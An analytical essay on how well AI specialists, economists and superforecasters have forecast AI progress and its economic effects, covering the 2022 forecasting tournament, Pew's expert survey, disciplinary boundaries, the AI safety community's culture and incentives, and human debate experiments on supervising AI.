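The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a broader comparison between specialists and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI tests, on which language models did much better than most participants had expected.

A simple way to score a probability is to subtract it from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, and the errors in the table are calculated from them.

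| What happened | Domain experts | Squared error | Superforecasters | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Result on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
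| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts were better on all four. But answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so neither group did well. The four results also aren't independent, since they all followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one success for the experts than to four.

The results on climate technology give another reason for caution. Domain experts predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less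 accurate about climate technology. AI specialists may know something about AI that superforecasters don't. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be a field where the more optimistic forecasts were closer to the outcome.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups were both far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than a rule that assumed no change, or one that continued the current trend.

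Short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-run risk, so the experts' better forecasts of mathematics scores are not evidence for or against their higher estimate of extinction risk.

### Famous mistakes and forgotten successes

The table marks the forecasts by individuals. "Open" means that the date hasn't arrived.

| Forecaster | Field | Capability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, about 1950 | Mathematics, automatic control | No date given | Unemployment worse than in the 1930s: wrong |
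| Simon, 1957–1966 | AI and economics | Machines able to do any work by 1985: wrong | No mass unemployment: right |
| Heilbroner, 1960s | Economics | No date given | Human labour gradually redundant: wrong so far |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Economics | Computers unlikely to drive in traffic: wrong | None |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Economics and AI | 47% of jobs at high risk by about 2033: open | None |
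| Autor, 2015 | Economics | "Immense" obstacles: too pessimistic, but no date | None |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI | AI better at reading scans by 2026: partly right | No need to train radiologists: wrong |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI | 90% of code by September 2025: wrong | 10–20% unemployment by May 2030: open |

When AI specialists misjudged capability, they mostly expected advances too early, while economists mostly expected them too late. Which group looks more accurate therefore depends on the decade. Simon expected too much progress in 1965, and the superforecasters expected too little in 2022. Specialists have done better recently, but progress has been unusually fast in this period, which favours anyone who expects a lot from AI.

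The specialists have not forecast AI's effects better than others have. Wiener and Hinton were wrong, and Simon was right for reasons he took from economics. Economists don't have a clearly better record either, given Heilbroner's warning and the towns that lost their factories to Chinese competition. Those who expect small effects can also be right without skill, because employment and output change little in most years. The simple rules in the tournament were usually right for the same reason. A forecast of little change would stay right until AI changed the economy, if it ever did.

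The individual forecasts are also a biased sample, because people remember bold claims by famous scientists that turned out false. Suppose AI specialists make 100 forecasts and 70 come true. If people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will remember 15 failures and 7 successes, and conclude that specialists are wrong about two-thirds of the time. Simon's sentence about machines doing any work is famous, while Langlois calls Simon's more successful 1960 essay "somewhat neglected". Ray Kurzweil's prediction, published in 1990, that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998 came true in 1997, but few people now quote it.

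Economists' errors are easier to forget, because a prediction that workers will adjust sounds unremarkable and no single person is to blame if it proves wrong. A list of famous mistakes will therefore tend to make AI specialists look worse than economists, even if both are wrong equally often.

METR's trial and the tournament avoid this problem, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and recorded everybody's forecasts. However, METR compared the two professions on a single number, and none of the tournament's 38 resolved questions was about AI's effect on jobs or growth. Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 come closer, including those on labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. The programmers and researchers in METR's survey also made a forecast that can be checked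 sooner. The median respondent expects AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, up from 2 a year earlier.

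## Who gets counted as an expert on AI's effects?

The results of comparing AI experts with economists or the public depend partly on who counts as an AI expert. Karger and colleagues included policy researchers at think tanks, while AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. About 42% of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, probably a much higher share than among all AI researchers.

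### A thousand experts from 21 conferences

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults in the second half of 2024. A quarter of the experts were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss, compared with 56% of the public. Over the next 20 years, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to mean fewer American jobs. More of the public than of the experts were unsure, and among people who gave a definite answer, the figures were about 43% and 77%.

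To find experts, Pew's researchers listed people who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. They emailed 7,933 of them, and the response rate was 12%. The conferences included NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, as well as business events and meetings on fairness, ethics and government policy. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Brian Kennedy confirms that the experts included people who study AI's social impacts, so Pew's result didn't come from engineers alone.

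Social-impact researchers were probably a small minority, though, because NeurIPS publishes far more papers than the conferences on fairness and ethics. Pew broke the answers down by gender, age and employer but not by field, so we can't tell whether these researchers worried more than the engineers did. Economists qualified only if they had appeared at one of the conferences, so a labour economist who had studied automation for ten years but published only in economics journals was excluded. A doctoral student with one paper on image recognition was eligible, and two in five respondents were students.

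| Group | Expect AI's impact on the US to be positive | More excited than concerned | Expect AI to benefit them personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 56% | 47% | 76% |
| Men | 63% | 53% | 81% |
| Women | 36% | 30% | 64% |
| Experts at universities | 55% | 45% | 75% |
| Experts at private companies | 63% | 54% | 80% |
| American public | 17% | 11% | 24% |

Men made up 74% of the experts. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive impact, instead of 56%. The gender mix therefore affects this figure, but no mix would bring it close to the public's 17%.

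The experts' optimism varied by job. They were more likely than the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%) and fewer lawyers (38% against 23%), but less likely to expect fewer teachers. Almost three-quarters expected fewer cashiers. Since only 39% expected fewer jobs overall, at least a third of the experts must have expected fewer cashiers but not fewer jobs overall. That is a judgement about how an economy adjusts, and most of these experts have no special training in it.

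### Computer scientists who write about society

A list of conference speakers can include social scientists only if they contribute to AI's own research literature. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) measured how much of that literature's writing about society comes from social scientists.

Markus and colleagues collected 101,919 AI papers that researchers had posted to a public repository between 2014 and 2024, and used each author's earlier publications to work out their discipline. An author with at least 90% of their work in one broad area, such as computer science and engineering, got that area as a label, and anyone else got two labels. Research assistants then marked about 1,000 sentences as societal or not. A sentence counted as societal if it mentioned a value such as safety or fairness, or a social problem such as hate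 speech. Markus and colleagues used these examples to train a program to classify the sentences in every paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion.

On average, 20.9% of sentences were societal in papers by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, compared with 7.8% in papers by teams of only computer scientists. But the share of all societal sentences that came from computer-science-only teams rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

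These are shares of a growing total, so the decline doesn't mean that social scientists have left. If AI papers contained 1,000 societal sentences in 2014 and 10,000 in 2024, the number written by teams with social scientists would have risen from 257 to 380 even as their share fell. Their output would have fallen only if the total had grown less than about sevenfold.

There is better evidence that computer scientists have taken up social questions. Computer-science teams wrote a steady majority of the papers, and the overall proportion of societal content showed no clear trend. If both stayed constant, the societal content of the average paper by such a team must have risen by about 45% (71.2 / 49.0 ≈ 1.45).

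Teams with social scientists did write a shrinking share of the papers. Some social scientists may prefer their own journals, which the repository mostly leaves out. Others may have published so much with programmers that the method labels them computer scientists, a possibility that Markus and colleagues raise themselves. The paper also puts the societal share of all sentences at 26%, which is puzzling because it is higher than the average for any type of team.

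A sentence about society doesn't show that its author knows anything about the subject. If a paper opens by calling hate speech a serious problem and then presents a slightly better filter, the study still counts the opening. The study therefore shows who writes about social questions in AI papers, but not how well they answer them.

### What each field accepts as evidence

Suppose a computer scientist, an economist and a sociologist want to know whether AI will replace junior lawyers. The computer scientist gives an AI model a set of contracts and counts its mistakes. The economist fits a statistical model to data on past employment at law firms. The sociologist spends a year at one firm, watching what the juniors do and who checks the software's drafts.

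The contract test could reveal an ability that no firm has used yet, but not whether any firm will use it. The employment data would show what has happened across the country, but could mislead if next year's AI is very different. A year of fieldwork at one firm might reveal that juniors learn by making mistakes on dull documents, which the test and the employment data wouldn't show, but it couldn't provide a national total.

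Researchers learn to trust the kind of evidence their own field uses, and this affects who gets published and invited to speak. A reviewer for a machine-learning conference might ask a sociologist for a benchmark, while a reviewer for an economics journal might ask a computer scientist what happens when wages change. Both requests are reasonable, but they can exclude people who know something useful.

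The boundaries inside AI research are also in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. Under this definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is an AI safety researcher. They argue that the definition conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work.

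The forum post *Against Conflating Expertise* suggests that polymaths may understand AI's effects better than technical specialists, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari may be better prepared for the subject than LeCun. But it includes no forecasts by Harari to compare with LeCun's. Knowing some history, law and economics helps, but someone who does can still be wrong in all three fields.

### The culture of AI safety

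In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how one group of researchers gained so much influence over what people fear from AI. They describe a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds online forums about humanity's future, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up building language models at a company. The same community supplied the books, career advice and research papers.

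Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They study four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They also note that in 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects before his exchange went bankrupt.

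A history of how people came to believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Students also learn about evolution from a small set of books and teachers. But it does affect how much their agreement should count. If *n* people make equally good estimates and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

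If the correlation between people's judgements were 0.2, a made-up figure, 100 people would count as about five independent judgements. Adding another thousand people from the same forums would hardly raise that number. The same formula applies to economists, several of whom took the same 23% figure from Acemoglu when they forecast AI's effect on productivity.

When someone posted the paper's introduction on LessWrong, a forum many safety researchers use, none of the three comments addressed its argument. The main complaint was that the text was hard to read. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gave more substantial replies. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said most academics dismissed the field as fringe until recently, so its members had reason to build their own institutions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo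 Research, objected that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when models change so quickly.

Some people in the field share the criticism. Krueger has listed his colleagues' reasons for not publishing in the usual places, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that studies of scheming AI will repeat the mistakes of scientists who overinterpreted the signs apes made. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of AI safety.

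A more sympathetic account comes from sociology. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026) describes AI safety as a space between fields, in which people with mixed credentials connect universities, companies, non-profits and governments. On this view, the field's unclear boundaries help these people work together and aren't a sign of immaturity or deception.

Independent checks would make the community's habits less of a worry, because a result that outsiders can reproduce doesn't depend on where its author learned the subject. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.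 He didn't code economics papers, so his pilot can't show whether AI safety is worse than other fields.

### Money, fear and reputation

Employees who own shares in an AI company gain if investors believe AI will transform the economy. It is less obvious which forecast about jobs helps them, because a warning of mass unemployment makes the product sound powerful but also raises the chance of taxes and regulation.

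Companies can also affect what outsiders read without changing what any employee thinks. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. If they are right, the papers would give a misleading picture as a group even if each one were honest.

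People who chose AI safety because they feared AI are another biased sample. Suppose 10% of computer science students fear a catastrophe, and they are nine times as likely as the others to go into safety research. Half of the students who enter the field would have feared a catastrophe before they started. The same arithmetic would apply to students who become AI engineers because they admire the technology.

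Economists have incentives to stay close to existing models. A reviewer can check a paper that extends a familiar model more easily than one that starts from scratch, and an economist who predicts 3% growth risks less embarrassment than one who predicts 30%. Such caution has some merit. Ajeya observes in a forum post that courts' conservative standards of evidence cause some wrong verdicts, but that looser standards would probably give governments more freedom to punish people they dislike.

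Critics of the AI industry have career interests too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the introduction to the special issue on AI and power that carried Ahmed's paper. The introduction argues that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish. But the special issue may itself have been less likely to accept a paper that found the industry's influence harmless.

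It's easy to invent a motive like this for anyone, so we need evidence that such motives change forecasts. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pay could explain this gap, but people who trust companies are also more likely to join them, and employees may know about safeguards that professors don't. The two groups differed much less in their expectations of AI's impact on the country. That gap was eight points, only just larger than chance would usually produce.

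Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports a similar pattern from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. AI researchers in industry were somewhat more willing than the British public to let companies train models on any publicly available data (25% against 20%), while academic researchers agreed with the public. These are opinions about what companies should be allowed to do, not forecasts.

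Two forecasting results are evidence against a strong bias towards hype among technical experts. In METR's trial, machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted almost the same speed-up as economists. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median computer scientist thought rapid progress less likely than the median economist did. But METR paid its forecasters for accuracy, which may have reduced any bias, and chief executives are not paid for accuracy when they give interviews.

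The evidence that interests matter is clearer in finance. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack showed in 1999 that after companies went public, "buy" recommendations from analysts at the banks that had managed the share sale did worse than those from other analysts. The banks' analysts were well placed to know the companies. But companies may also have picked banks whose analysts already liked them, so even here the effects of pay and selection are hard to separate.

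A better test for AI would be to collect forecasts from doctoral students before they take jobs and again two years later. If the students who joined AI companies were more optimistic from the start, the cause would be selection. If they became more optimistic after joining than those who stayed at universities, the cause could be pay, pressure from colleagues or what they learned about the models. The accuracy of their forecasts would help show whether they had learned something.

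### Economists inside AI organisations

Organisations that build or test AI models can combine the disciplines by employing economists, as Anthropic does with Peter McCrory and METR with Tom Cunningham. The drawback is that an economist paid by a laboratory takes on its interests. METR is a non-profit, but its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, as Transformer points out.

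These economists have made the discussion more precise. McCrory can separate what Claude could do from what people ask it to do, and Cunningham and colleagues have identified numbers that AI companies should publish. It is not known whether their forecasts are better than those of economists elsewhere. Testing this would require a set of dated forecasts from both groups, and McCrory's expectation that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year is only one such forecast.

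The best-known case for hiring social scientists in AI safety was about how to train AI, not about its effects on economies and organisations. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that training AI on people's judgements requires knowing how people reason and where they go wrong. One way to supervise a very capable AI system might be to have two systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They proposed testing this with people as the debaters, so that researchers could learn, before AI was good enough to take part, whether the honest side tends to win. Social scientists know how to design such experiments.

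Julian Michael and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023. Judges answered hard questions about a text they hadn't read, relying on arguments and short quotations from people who had. They were right 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers, and 74% when one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. Hearing both sides therefore improved judgements about the contents of a text. The test doesn't show that it would improve judgements about the future of an economy, or that adding social scientists to a research team makes the team's forecasts more accurate.

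Mixed panels have a disappointing record so far. AI experts and superforecasters argued for months in the 2022 tournament but hardly moved closer together in their views. Frey and Osborne combined economics with machine learning and still gave writers and application software developers only about a 4% chance of automation.

Averaging the forecasts of two professions cancels their errors only if they are wrong in opposite directions. In METR's trial, economists missed the result by 58 points and machine-learning experts by 57, so a panel with equal numbers of each would have missed by 57.5. The tournament's specialists guessed $4.00 too low for the price of green hydrogen, and the superforecasters $3.00 too low. Their average would have been $3.50 too low, which is worse than the superforecasters' own forecast.

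Averaging might work better for predicting when machines will gain an ability, since AI specialists have tended to expect this too early and economists too late. If engineers expect a robot plumber in 2032, economists expect one in 2060, and it arrives in 2045, the average is wrong by one year. But nobody would know in advance that the errors would cancel, and a panel would learn nothing about plumbing by simply averaging its members' dates.
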